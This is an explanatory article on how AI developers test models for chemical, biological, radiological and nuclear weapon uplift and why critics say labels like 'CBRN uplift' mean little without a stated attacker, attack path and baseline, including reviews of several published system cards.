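# Critiques of broad risk labels such as "CBRN uplift" in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

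## How a capability test is supposed to lead to a safety decision

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), test their major new models for abilities that could help someone do harm on a very large scale. Some of these tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The developer publishes the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a model, and usually sums them up under a broad risk label such as "CBRN uplift" or "High" biological and chemical capability. A risk label identifies a category of danger without specifying who the attacker is or how the harm would come about.

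A developer first chooses a risk label, such as "CBRN uplift", and then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its own rules call for stronger safeguards. Nobody can safely test whether a model helps people build a real weapon, so the developer runs proxy tests, which are harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. People inside the company use the results to judge whether the model has reached the threshold, and that judgment determines which safeguards the model needs before release. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes a similar process at Google DeepMind. The company studies how a model could cause severe harm, works out the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in it, tests for that ability often enough to have some notice, and applies a mitigation plan when the tests give warning.

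### Where the thresholds come from

Developers write these rules for themselves, in documents with names like "Responsible Scaling Policy" or "Preparedness Framework". The most convenient overview is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The first such policy appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories for measurable tiers of risk. Both let developers decide where to set those thresholds or tiers.

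The three most important policies here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the February version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Their first biological or CBRN thresholds were as follows in the first half of 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help | Towards what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
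| Anthropic: CBRN-3 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "significantly help" | making or obtaining, and deploying, CBRN weapons | online resources of 2023 |
| OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | "novice" actors with "a basic relevant technical background" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | creating "known biological or chemical threats" | tools available in 2021 |
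| Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift 1 | "a low-resourced actor" | "significantly assist" with scientific protocols | a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | no generative AI at all |

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which all three companies belong, compared six developers' wordings for *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) and described them as "slight variations" on one core threshold. The shared worry is that a model could make people with little scientific training significantly more able to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat than they would be with their other resources alone. OpenAI calls this "novice uplift", which Fortune (2025) explained as letting people with limited scientific knowledge create dangerous weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI each also have a higher threshold, for help to state programmes or to experts who want to design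 something new.

These differences matter. Anthropic's threshold covers four families of weapon, while OpenAI's covers only biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and uses them as the indicator for the whole category, so a "biological and chemical" verdict may rest mainly on biology. It moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a separate research list, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Google DeepMind defines its attacker by a lack of resources, while the other two define theirs by a lack of expertise, and it counts only harm on the scale of mass casualties. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), released in September 2025, applies the same level to "low to medium resourced actors" who get uplift "in reference scenarios". Anthropic and Google DeepMind both made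 further revisions in 2026, the latter in version 3.1 of its framework.

No developer in the comparison defines "significant" with a number. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this leaves each company to judge how much help is too much, and that the lack of a shared threshold may make results hard to compare between companies.

### Uplift and baseline

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the AI model than with the tools they already had. The baseline is what the same person achieves without the model, usually with internet search alone.

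Suppose a hundred people who have never mended a bicycle each have one afternoon to replace a broken chain. They have a search engine and the usual videos, and sixty of them succeed. A second hundred, just as inexperienced, can also put questions to an AI model, and seventy-five succeed. The baseline is 60 per cent, and the uplift is the gap between the groups:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it = 75% − 60% = 15 percentage points.

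A model could answer every question about bicycles correctly and still provide no uplift if the videos were already good enough. A professional mechanic would gain nothing from it either. If the organisers had given the first group only a printed manual from 2005, fewer of them would have succeeded and the same model would have shown a larger uplift. So an uplift figure means little unless we know who the people were and what they had to begin with. How the gap is expressed also matters. A rise from one success in a hundred to two is a single percentage point, yet it doubles the number of people who succeed, and for a crime that could kill thousands, the doubling may be the more important measure.

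The developers in the table differ most in their choice of baseline. The Frontier Model Forum explains the advantage of a fixed year. If evaluators instead compare each new model with whatever is available at the time, the uplift from each can look small while the absolute level of danger keeps rising. But a fixed year becomes outdated, and the Forum treats the right baseline as an open question. Evaluators also cannot give volunteers the internet as it was in 2023. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice and offers it mainly to clarify what the threshold means.

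### What each kind of test can observe

Before any test, evaluators have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability with careful prompts, extra tools and repeated tries. They commonly test a version that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals or steal the model. Even then, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model could do in the world, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

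Question sets are the quickest tests to run. The model either picks from a list of answers or writes its own, for instance by explaining what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Graders may compare its written answers with those of human specialists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists public sets including LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which covers knowledge close to what a malicious actor might want. Evaluators can easily repeat such tests on every new model, but they observe only the model's answers, not what happens when a person tries to act on them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that benchmark scores often connect only indirectly to real-world risk, and that evaluators too rarely check whether a benchmark measures what they think it measures.

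In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. They question the model at length, follow up on its replies and look for dangers that a fixed list of questions would miss. This shows whether experts consider the model's advice sound. It shows much less about a beginner, who may not know what to ask and may not notice when a reply is wrong.

In a planning trial, organisers randomly assign volunteer beginners to a group with the model or a group with ordinary tools, give both groups the same task on paper, and compare the results. A Frontier Model Forum taxonomy of biological tests classes these trials as controlled studies, which evaluators can run on paper, on a computer or in a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on whether access to a model materially improves a non-expert's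 ability to plan an attack, compared with public tools alone. Planning trials measure the quality of a plan, but not whether the planner could carry it out.

That requires a wet-lab trial, in which volunteers do physical laboratory work on safe stand-ins for the dangerous task, with or without the model's help. It is the only kind of test discussed here that lets evaluators directly observe tacit knowledge. This is practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as a steady hand or a sense of when a culture looks wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced funding for a large trial of this kind, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics.

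Wet-lab trials can overstate or understate the risk. The organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone, so volunteers may get further than an attacker would. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a small trial can miss a real effect because of statistical noise, and that a model that made no difference in one scenario might make one in a slightly different scenario. Trials are also so expensive that the Forum doubts developers can run one for every model. It suggests running periodic trials to gauge the state of the field and applying the findings to comparable models.

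### From scores to a verdict

Developers decide in advance which test scores call for a closer look. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, and Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds". A score above one of these thresholds does not by itself establish that the model has a dangerous capability. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reviews the results. It can decide that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve red-teaming by experts, a wet-lab study or an assessment by outsiders. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the panel's recommendations. The policy calls for "holistic judgment", so two reasonable panels could reach different conclusions from the same scores.

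The Frontier Model Forum describes a common approach in which evaluators begin with simpler tests and move to more demanding ones if needed. They may start by comparing the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe, and can stop if the new model is broadly weaker. Otherwise, they test whether the model can supply the skills or knowledge that most would-be attackers fail without, known as bottlenecks. If it seems to supply everything on the experts' list of bottlenecks, the evaluators may simulate a large part of the scenario with human volunteers.

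Evaluators call a result a rule-out if it is low enough to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and a rule-in if it shows that the model has it. In a typical rule-out, experts believe that novices fail because they lack a certain laboratory skill, and novices with the model still perform well below expert level at it, so evaluators conclude that the bottleneck remains. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this inference assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only once people get close to expert level. If a half-trained attacker can already do serious damage, the inference fails even if the test was accurate.

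Anthropic's 2025 policy also put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and if it could not, it treated the model as having crossed the threshold (a precautionary designation).

### From a verdict to safeguards

A model below the threshold needs only the ordinary protections. Google DeepMind considers the severe risk from such a model acceptable because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the scenarios of concern.

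Above the threshold, the developer has to do more to prevent misuse by customers. It has to train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious requests and show that persistent attackers cannot easily get past these defences. It also has to do more to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could remove the refusals. Anthropic calls these requirements the ASL-3 standard (for "AI Safety Level"). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company still commits to at least this standard at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI will not release a model with High capability until it judges that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a written argument that the risk is down to an appropriate level, and an internal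 body has to approve it before release.

If the verdict understates the risk, the company therefore releases a dangerous model with light protection, and if it overstates the risk, the company restricts a tool that could have been useful to legitimate scientists. Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that strong mitigations can slow innovation and reduce access.

### What a full threat model contains

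Whether a proxy test bears on a real danger depends on the threat model, a stated account of how the harm would happen. A full one has five parts:

1. the actor: who would do this, with what training, alone or in a group;
2. the actor's starting resources, such as money, time, equipment and the tools already to hand;
3. the steps that lead from the intention to the harm;
4. the step or steps at which the AI model helps, and how far the actor would have got there without it;
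5. the outcome, meaning the kind of harm and its size.

The developers' policies require much of this. Anthropic committed to map the most likely and most consequential combinations of actor, attack pathway, bottleneck and type of harm, and to argue that none of the threat models it left untested posed substantial risk. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can identify a causal path to severe harm, which it defines as death or serious injury for thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

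The published thresholds are much less detailed. Anthropic's is the fullest of the three, and it describes the actor and the resources fairly well, as someone with a basic scientific education and no specialised expertise, who has funding and up to a year. But it reduces the steps to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a CBRN weapon, without stating which of them the model would help with, and the weapon could be anything from a chemical agent to a nuclear device. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, points out that OpenAI's threshold leaves it unclear whether a model counts as High when it enables 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it was not clear how far its own levels might translate into real-world harm.

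What, then, may a reader conclude when a developer reports that a model did, or did not, reach "CBRN uplift"?

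## The critics' argument: a score needs a stated attacker, path and comparison

Very little, according to critics of these labels, unless the developer also states who the attacker is, which path leads to the harm, and what the attacker could have done without the model. Different writers put the complaint differently, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A capability test measures how well a model, or a person using it, does a particular task under particular conditions.
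2. Readers of a risk label want to know something else: how much the model adds to the chance that somebody causes mass harm.
3. How much a given test performance adds to that chance depends on the attacker, the path and the comparison. It can be a great deal or nothing.
4. Developers usually leave at least one of these unstated.
5. So readers usually cannot get from the reported result to the danger.

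Almost everyone accepts that a score and a danger are different things. The critics' argument depends on two further claims, that the same score can go with very different dangers and that developers leave out information readers need. The first is mostly a matter of arithmetic, and anyone can check the second in the published policies. Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a milder version of the complaint in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, which concerns AI systems that carry out scientific tasks. They write that decision-makers increasingly receive results whose meaning depends on design choices that evaluators left implicit or documented poorly.

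### How the same result can mean different dangers

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares an attack to climbing a ladder to reach a gate. Would-be attackers already have some rungs, such as training, money, equipment or staff. An AI model can add more, but the attacker reaches the gate only if every necessary rung is in place. The risk a model creates therefore depends on whether its user is a beginner, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation or a state.

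Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give a similar idea a mathematical form. An attack has several steps, and all of them have to succeed, so for a path with four steps

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

Each p is the chance that a given kind of attacker gets through that step, having got through all the steps before it.

The numbers in the following table are invented, and the steps do not stand for any real procedure. In each pair of rows, the AI model helps with step 2 only.

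| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, alone | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Beginner, with the model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Expert team, alone | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.324 |
| Expert team, with the model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 0.365 |
| Beginner who cannot do step 4, alone | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Beginner who cannot do step 4, with the model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

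The model raises the chance of success for the beginner in the top rows from 0.5% to 2%, a fourfold increase. The expert team's chance grows by only an eighth, because the team was already good at step 2. But the team gains about four percentage points, while the beginner gains one and a half. Which one looks more worrying therefore depends on whether the developer reports the ratio or the difference.

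The bottom rows matter most for the critics' case. This person is as good at step 2 as the other beginner and gets as much help with it. A proxy test of step 2 would therefore score both at 10 per cent without the model and 40 per cent with it. Yet the model quadruples one person's chance of causing harm and leaves the other's unchanged.

The baseline matters here, as it did with the bicycle chain. The model raises the first beginner's 0.1 at step 2 fourfold, to 0.4. If a search engine alone would raise it to 0.3, the model's result is only a third higher than that baseline.

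The number of attempts also matters. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as attempts per year, times the chance of success, times the harm from each success. In the invented example, the model adds 2.7 times as much to the expert team's chance of success as to the beginner's (0.0405 against 0.015). If each success does the same harm, beginners account for more of the added expected harm once they make more than 2.7 attempts for every attempt by an expert team. So a developer could report a correct uplift figure for each group without showing which group is the larger problem.

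The multiplication hides one difficulty. Anterola and colleagues point out that a team that clears one laboratory stage is more likely to clear the next, because the same skills help with both. So a beginner whom the model helped past step 2 may be worse at step 3 than the rare beginner who got there unaided, in which case 0.02 is too high. But a model that helps with step 2 may also help with other steps, which would raise the figure, and a test of one step can't show which effect is larger.

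No published study has all the figures needed for a real table of this kind, but specialists expect this pattern. According to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, states and similarly equipped groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level. But even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialist staff and advanced facilities. In the same review, they suggest that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete beginners, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial with complete beginners could understate the help that a slightly better-trained attacker would get. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report uplift separately for each group of users. They also warn against comparing existing uplift estimates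 directly, because the studies behind them range from written questions to laboratory work.

### What an average hides

Evaluators who have a clear attacker and path in mind can still lose that information when they average the results. In an invented test with equal numbers of questions on two threats, one model gets 95 per cent right on the first threat and 35 per cent on the second, while another model gets 65 per cent on both. If advice becomes good enough to act on at around 90 per cent, the first model is dangerous on one threat and the second model on neither, but both have a mean score of 65 per cent.

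An overall score can also hide progress on hard questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that many tasks in biology tests no longer provide useful information about models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers think are relevant to real risks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test has 200 questions and every recent model gets 150 of them right. If an older model answers 10 of the remaining 50 correctly and a newer one answers 30, the score triples on the questions that still distinguish between models, while the overall score rises only from 80 to 90 per cent.

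A mean is an especially poor summary of the steps on a single path, because the chances at each step multiply. A model that always succeeds at three of the four steps and always fails at the other scores 75 per cent on average, but an attacker who depends on it at all four steps has no chance. A model that succeeds three times in four at every step has the same average, but gives that attacker a chance of about 32 per cent (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

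The "CBRN" label also averages across four classes of weapon, giving them a single verdict although the obstacles differ. For nuclear weapons, CSIS lists enriched uranium, precision manufacturing, specialised facilities and state authority, none of which an AI model can give an ordinary person. But a state that already has scientists, industry and a civil nuclear programme might get real help from a model with design or procurement. In biology, the main obstacles are materials and laboratory work, which a technically capable insider may already have dealt with. A radiological weapon requires radioactive material, and a chemical attacker has to make or obtain the full quantity needed, because chemicals do not multiply as pathogens do.

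A finding of "no significant CBRN uplift" could therefore be right for lone beginners in all four weapon classes but wrong for a state's nuclear programme. Some developers have moved away from the broad label. Anterola and colleagues record that by April 2026 Anthropic's two weapons thresholds named only chemical and biological weapons. This leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, but the two remaining classes still differ from each other, and each has a range of possible attackers.

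### What developers' policies say about the attacker and the path

This would be harmless if developers told readers which attacker and path they had in mind. To find out whether they do, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies that twelve developers had published by 21 April 2026, for a master's project at Tsinghua University titled *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) marked the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. Some criteria concern risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm. The table combines the two sets of findings.

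| Developer | CBRN attacker in the policy, from Zhang | Mark for risk modelling, from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | "low and moderate skill actors"; "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | 41% |
| xAI | none | 31% |
| Anthropic | people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree; "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | 29% |
| OpenAI | "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background; "an expert" | 18% |
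| G42 | someone with "only introductory biology experience" | 15% |
| Nvidia | none | 14% |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | 13% |
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | 11% |
| Cohere | none | 9% |
| Microsoft | a medium-skilled actor with, for example, a STEM education; an expert with a relevant PhD | 5% |
| Magic | "non-expert malicious actor or an expert" | 4% |
| Naver | none | 4% |

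Four of the twelve companies describe no CBRN attacker. Another four (Amazon, Google DeepMind, Magic and Meta) mention skill or resources without explaining how much money makes a group "well-resourced" or what separates low skill from moderate. The other four at least give a level of education, although Anthropic elsewhere refers to "well-resourced" attackers without further detail. The fullest profile Zhang found, from the small developer Magic, is of a cyberattacker rather than a CBRN attacker. It describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and a million dollars on computing.

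Developers use the word "novice" for people with different skills. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report from Shanghai AI Lab, a novice has less than undergraduate-level knowledge of biology and only basic facilities at home. OpenAI uses the word for someone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. A model might help one of these people a great deal and the other hardly at all, and a developer could truthfully report either result as a finding about novices.

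The marks for the path are also low. Half of the companies scored 13 per cent or less, where 10 per cent means a company barely acknowledges the matter and 25 per cent means it partly addresses it. The mark combines whether the company publishes its risk models, how well it explains its method, and whether outsiders check the models. On publication alone, Meta and xAI did best with 50 per cent each, and Microsoft got zero. Companies could redact dangerous details without losing marks, so secrecy about those details does not explain the low scores. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were.

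These marks cover every kind of danger in a policy, including cyberattacks. Stelling and colleagues measured the companies against industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. The assessors read only the policies, so a company may do much better work internally than its mark suggests. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that SaferAI helped G42 write its policy. These caveats don't much affect the critics' point, which is about what readers can see.

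A developer may describe the attacker or the path without describing the other. xAI set out five concrete steps in the misuse of AI to design biological or chemical weapons. Stelling and colleagues considered this the best published example in the industry, but Zhang found no description of the attacker in a later version of the same policy. Microsoft gives education levels for its attackers but says almost nothing about the path. A reader who finds one part of a threat model should therefore not assume that the rest exists.

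Several of these policies promise realistic testing. OpenAI, for instance, wants its elicitation to come close to the most that attackers could be expected to achieve, and Microsoft wants to allow for the resources attackers would have. Zhang objects that "realism is an actor-relative property". Without a description of the attacker, nobody can check whether a test was realistic.

The realistic number of tries, for example, depends on the attacker. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly once in every twenty attempts. Someone who asks five times has about a 23 per cent chance of getting at least one correct answer, and someone who asks a hundred times has a chance of more than 99 per cent. An impatient attacker might stop after five tries, while a patient one could make a hundred but would benefit only if able to recognise a correct answer among some ninety-five wrong ones, which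 a beginner may be unable to do.

Zhang also concludes that if each developer assumes a different attacker, each measures "a delta against a different zero", and two companies may appear to have measured the same risk when they have not. Ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct have a similar problem. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found in 2022 that correlations between six agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and that differences in what the agencies chose to include accounted for 38 per cent of the divergence.

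Zhang argues that developers can describe their attackers in the same terms and still disagree about which ones matter, and that readers could then at least see the disagreement. That seems right as an answer to the objection that companies have good reasons to worry about different attackers, so a common format would force them into a false agreement. Developers could still choose an easy attacker, but they would have to do so in public.

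At least one developer has conceded part of the critics' case. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic, in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, considered the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds too loosely specified to judge confidently whether a model passes it.

### What a full statement would contain

Musheno, writing for CSIS in August 2026, lists six things that an evaluation of a dangerous capability should measure: the harmful outcome and its threshold; the attacker and what that attacker already has; the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens; the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; the human and physical obstacles that remain; and whether the same capability also helps defenders.

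Most of this matches the five parts of a threat model. Developers most easily overlook the item about remaining obstacles, which corresponds to steps 3 and 4 in the invented example. Those steps determine whether help at step 2 matters. The benefit to defenders is different because it bears on whether a company should release a model, and a reader does not need it to understand a test result.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turned similar demands into a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Its authors consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the standard, a report must state the type of attacker, the route of misuse and the AI capability that would make it possible. It must also state whether each test's score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks that capability. For full credit, the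 developer must give the score ranges that would count as such evidence and disclose whether it fixed them before running the test.

The standard includes sample wording, which shows that these details can be stated briefly. The sample threat model concerns a small group of novices, with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, who want to make a known dangerous agent. It assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for such people, so PhD-level advice on those techniques would be concerning. The sample test has a cut-off of 60 per cent, which is the score of human novices. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks the skill, while a higher score would be only weak evidence that it has it. Because all of this is stated, a reader can dispute any part of it, for example by doubting that laboratory technique is the barrier.

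The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of the AI model Beam, describes a trial that comes close to meeting the standard. Participants stood in for novice attackers and wrote plans for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. They had help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and did not know which one. The report states the attacker (a novice), the path (one known pathogen, with no need for new research) and the comparison (Kimi K3). It also warns that the result may not carry over to other pathogens or attackers.

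A reader can therefore see that the trial addresses what Beam adds to a rival model, while OpenAI's question is what a model adds to the tools of 2021. The developer concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but it also reports a small sample and one outlier. With so few participants, the lack of a visible difference is weak evidence that there is none. Stating the threat model makes such a result easier to judge but does not strengthen the evidence.

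### Which gap does the most damage

Zhang holds that results which do not specify an attacker "cannot be reliably interpreted". This is too strong if it means that readers learn nothing from such results. If a new model beats an old one on every question in the same test, readers have good reason to think that the new model would help any attacker at least as much as the old one with those questions, though they cannot tell how much the difference matters.

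The comparison is the easiest missing part for a reader to supply. Many of the question sets are public and often have published scores for human experts or students. Readers can compare a model's score with these even if the system card omits them. They cannot do this for private tests, or for trials in which the developer does not explain what the group without the model could use.

If the attacker isn't stated, the gap is harder to fill, but a reader can try out several possibilities. The wording of the threshold usually gives some idea of who the developer had in mind. In the invented example, the model multiplied the chance of success by four for one beginner and by about 1.1 for the expert team, and made no difference for the person who was stuck at step 4. That range is wide, but knowing it keeps a reader from taking any one figure as the whole answer.

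A missing path seems the most damaging gap. Without the steps to an attack, a reader cannot tell whether the test concerns something that attackers find difficult, or what obstacles would remain if the model solved it. A reader who has the steps can consider one attacker after another, but only a specialist could work out the steps from a description of the attacker. Zhang would start with the attacker instead, arguing that the risk depends on a person's skills and resources as much as on the model, and a step that stops a beginner may indeed not slow down an expert.

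Anterola and colleagues divide the path to a biological attack into six stages and find that existing tests mostly cover the early ones, where the main obstacle is a lack of information. There are no agreed AI tests for the later stages, where the obstacles are largely physical and the consequences potentially greatest. A high score is therefore most likely to concern the early stages, which are the weakest evidence of whether an attacker would complete the attack.

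Publishing the path would not solve every problem. Anterola and colleagues listed the attackers and stages and tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological risk from them, but could not because there was too little public evidence on how likely people are to succeed at each stage.

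## What outside reviewers found in published test reports

In 2024 and 2025, several outside reviewers checked whether the results in published system cards supported the developers' conclusions. They found three kinds of fault. Some threat models were unclear, so readers couldn't tell which danger a test was meant to represent. Some tests were weak, so their scores would reveal little about the danger even if everyone agreed on the threat model. Some reports left out facts that readers needed to interpret an otherwise decent test. A developer can often fix poor reporting by adding a sentence to the system card, but it has to replace a weak test, and to fix an unclear threat model it has to decide which danger it is worried about.

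### OpenAI's o1-preview

Luca Righetti, who later helped write the STREAM reporting standard, wrote the earliest of the reviews in 2024. It concerns a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, but it is still a good example of how outsiders can check a developer's claim to have ruled out a dangerous capability.

Under OpenAI's policy at the time, a model that helped experts create a known threat counted as Medium risk. A model that enabled people with only basic training to do so counted as High, and OpenAI had promised not to release such a model until safeguards brought the risk down. OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium in its *o1 system card*, on the grounds that making a biological weapon takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". It was still developing a laboratory trial with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and in the meantime it used three sets of multiple-choice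 questions as early indicators.

Righetti asked whether each set was clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory, and whether the model clearly failed it. Both must be true to rule out that the model could give such help. A model that fails an easier test will presumably fail at the real task too. But a model that fails a very hard test may still be good enough to coach a novice, and passing an easy test doesn't rule out that ability either.

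| Test | o1-preview | Human experts | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Clear failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (find the mistake in a laboratory protocol) | 81% | about 79%, with internet search | Yes | No |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69% | no figure given | Plausibly | Unknown |
| Cloning Scenarios (work out the result of multi-step DNA experiments) | 39% | 60%, with specialised software | No | Yes, on this set-up |

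None of the three earns a clear yes in both columns.

On ProtocolQA, OpenAI's chart showed near-final versions of o1-preview scoring about 74 per cent, and the text added that the final version scored 81 per cent. OpenAI left out the expert score, which came from the organisation that built the test. With 108 questions, chance alone can move a score of 81 per cent by about seven points either way, so the results gave no reason to place o1-preview below expert level. Leaving out the expert score was a reporting fault, and including it would have shown readers that the test could no longer be used to rule out dangerous capability.

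The tacit knowledge test was private, and OpenAI gave neither a sample question nor an expert score. OpenAI described the o1 models as "non-trivially" better than the older GPT-4o, although o1-preview's 69.1 per cent was barely above GPT-4o's 66.7. Righetti pointed out that well-known public tests contain many questions with wrong or disputed answers, so an expert might score no higher than 69 per cent. The system card that OpenAI (2024) published for the full o1 model that December largely confirmed this. It gave the median expert's score as 57 per cent and the experts' consensus score as 80, and every model it listed, including GPT-4o, beat the median expert.

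Only Cloning Scenarios showed a gap in the experts' favour. Its designers wanted to know whether AI could help professional biologists with new research, and some biological threats require no cloning, so a model could fail this test and still be useful to a novice. Righetti also wondered whether something had gone wrong with the measurement, because four of the five model versions scored exactly 39.4 per cent. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI used only 33 questions, so each is worth about three percentage points and 39.4 per cent means 13 right answers. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 17 points either way. The gap between the models' 39 per cent and the experts' 60 per cent is therefore probably real, but this test can't measure it precisely.

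Righetti also worried about elicitation. The model had to answer each cloning question in one go and without the software the experts used, whereas a person working with it could break the problem into pieces. The US AI Safety Institute later gave several models such software and saw no clear effect on their cloning scores. In an earlier OpenAI test with long written answers, novices scored 20–30 per cent with the internet and 50–70 per cent with GPT-4o's help, yet OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o alone scored about zero on what seem to be similar questions. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading in between. If it did not, testing a model alone can badly understate what a person and the model can do together.

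There is also a tension in OpenAI's reasoning. The 81 per cent score on ProtocolQA was a warning if skill at answering laboratory questions is a good early indicator of help in the laboratory. If it is a poor indicator, the question sets did not support the verdict, which then rested on a general belief about laboratory work. Another result in the same system card fits better with the view that it is a good indicator. OpenAI had biologists compare o1-preview's answers with those of human experts, and they judged the model's easier to carry out in a laboratory 74 per cent of the time. However, the biologists were judging written instructions that nobody in the study tried to follow.

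The main problems were in OpenAI's tests and how it reported them. The threat model was a smaller problem, since OpenAI had named both the attacker, someone with basic training, and the obstacle, hands-on skill. Righetti credited OpenAI with publishing enough to make the criticism possible. He concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview was High risk, and he did not know whether OpenAI could either.

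### Three system cards from spring 2025

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the latest reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main finding was that none of the three companies had explained which results would have changed its verdict. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, which he had published shortly before, made some of the same criticisms.

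The OpenAI model was o3, whose system card OpenAI (2025) had released in April. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have made them High. It cited four tests as support. OpenAI noted that scores on one were approaching saturation, and Stein-Perlman observed that the model matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. A reader might reasonably infer that o3 had already crossed the threshold. OpenAI may have had good reasons for thinking otherwise, but it did not give them, and "on the cusp" is informative only if readers know where the threshold is.

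Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has faults of all three kinds. Google compared the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests with those of earlier Gemini models but gave no human scores. It also checked the results against internal "alert thresholds" that it did not publish for CBRN. Google says the knowledge in such questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so only low scores are reassuring, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the earlier models on all six tests.

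The verdict therefore depended on open-ended questions, which specialists in biology, radiology and nuclear matters assessed. Google concluded that the model did not "consistently or completely" get a low-resourced attacker through "key bottleneck stages", but it did not name the stages or say how often would count as "consistently". It also argued that much of what the model produced was already available from Gemini 2.0. That is irrelevant to Google's own threshold, which compares an attacker who has the model with one who has no generative AI at all.

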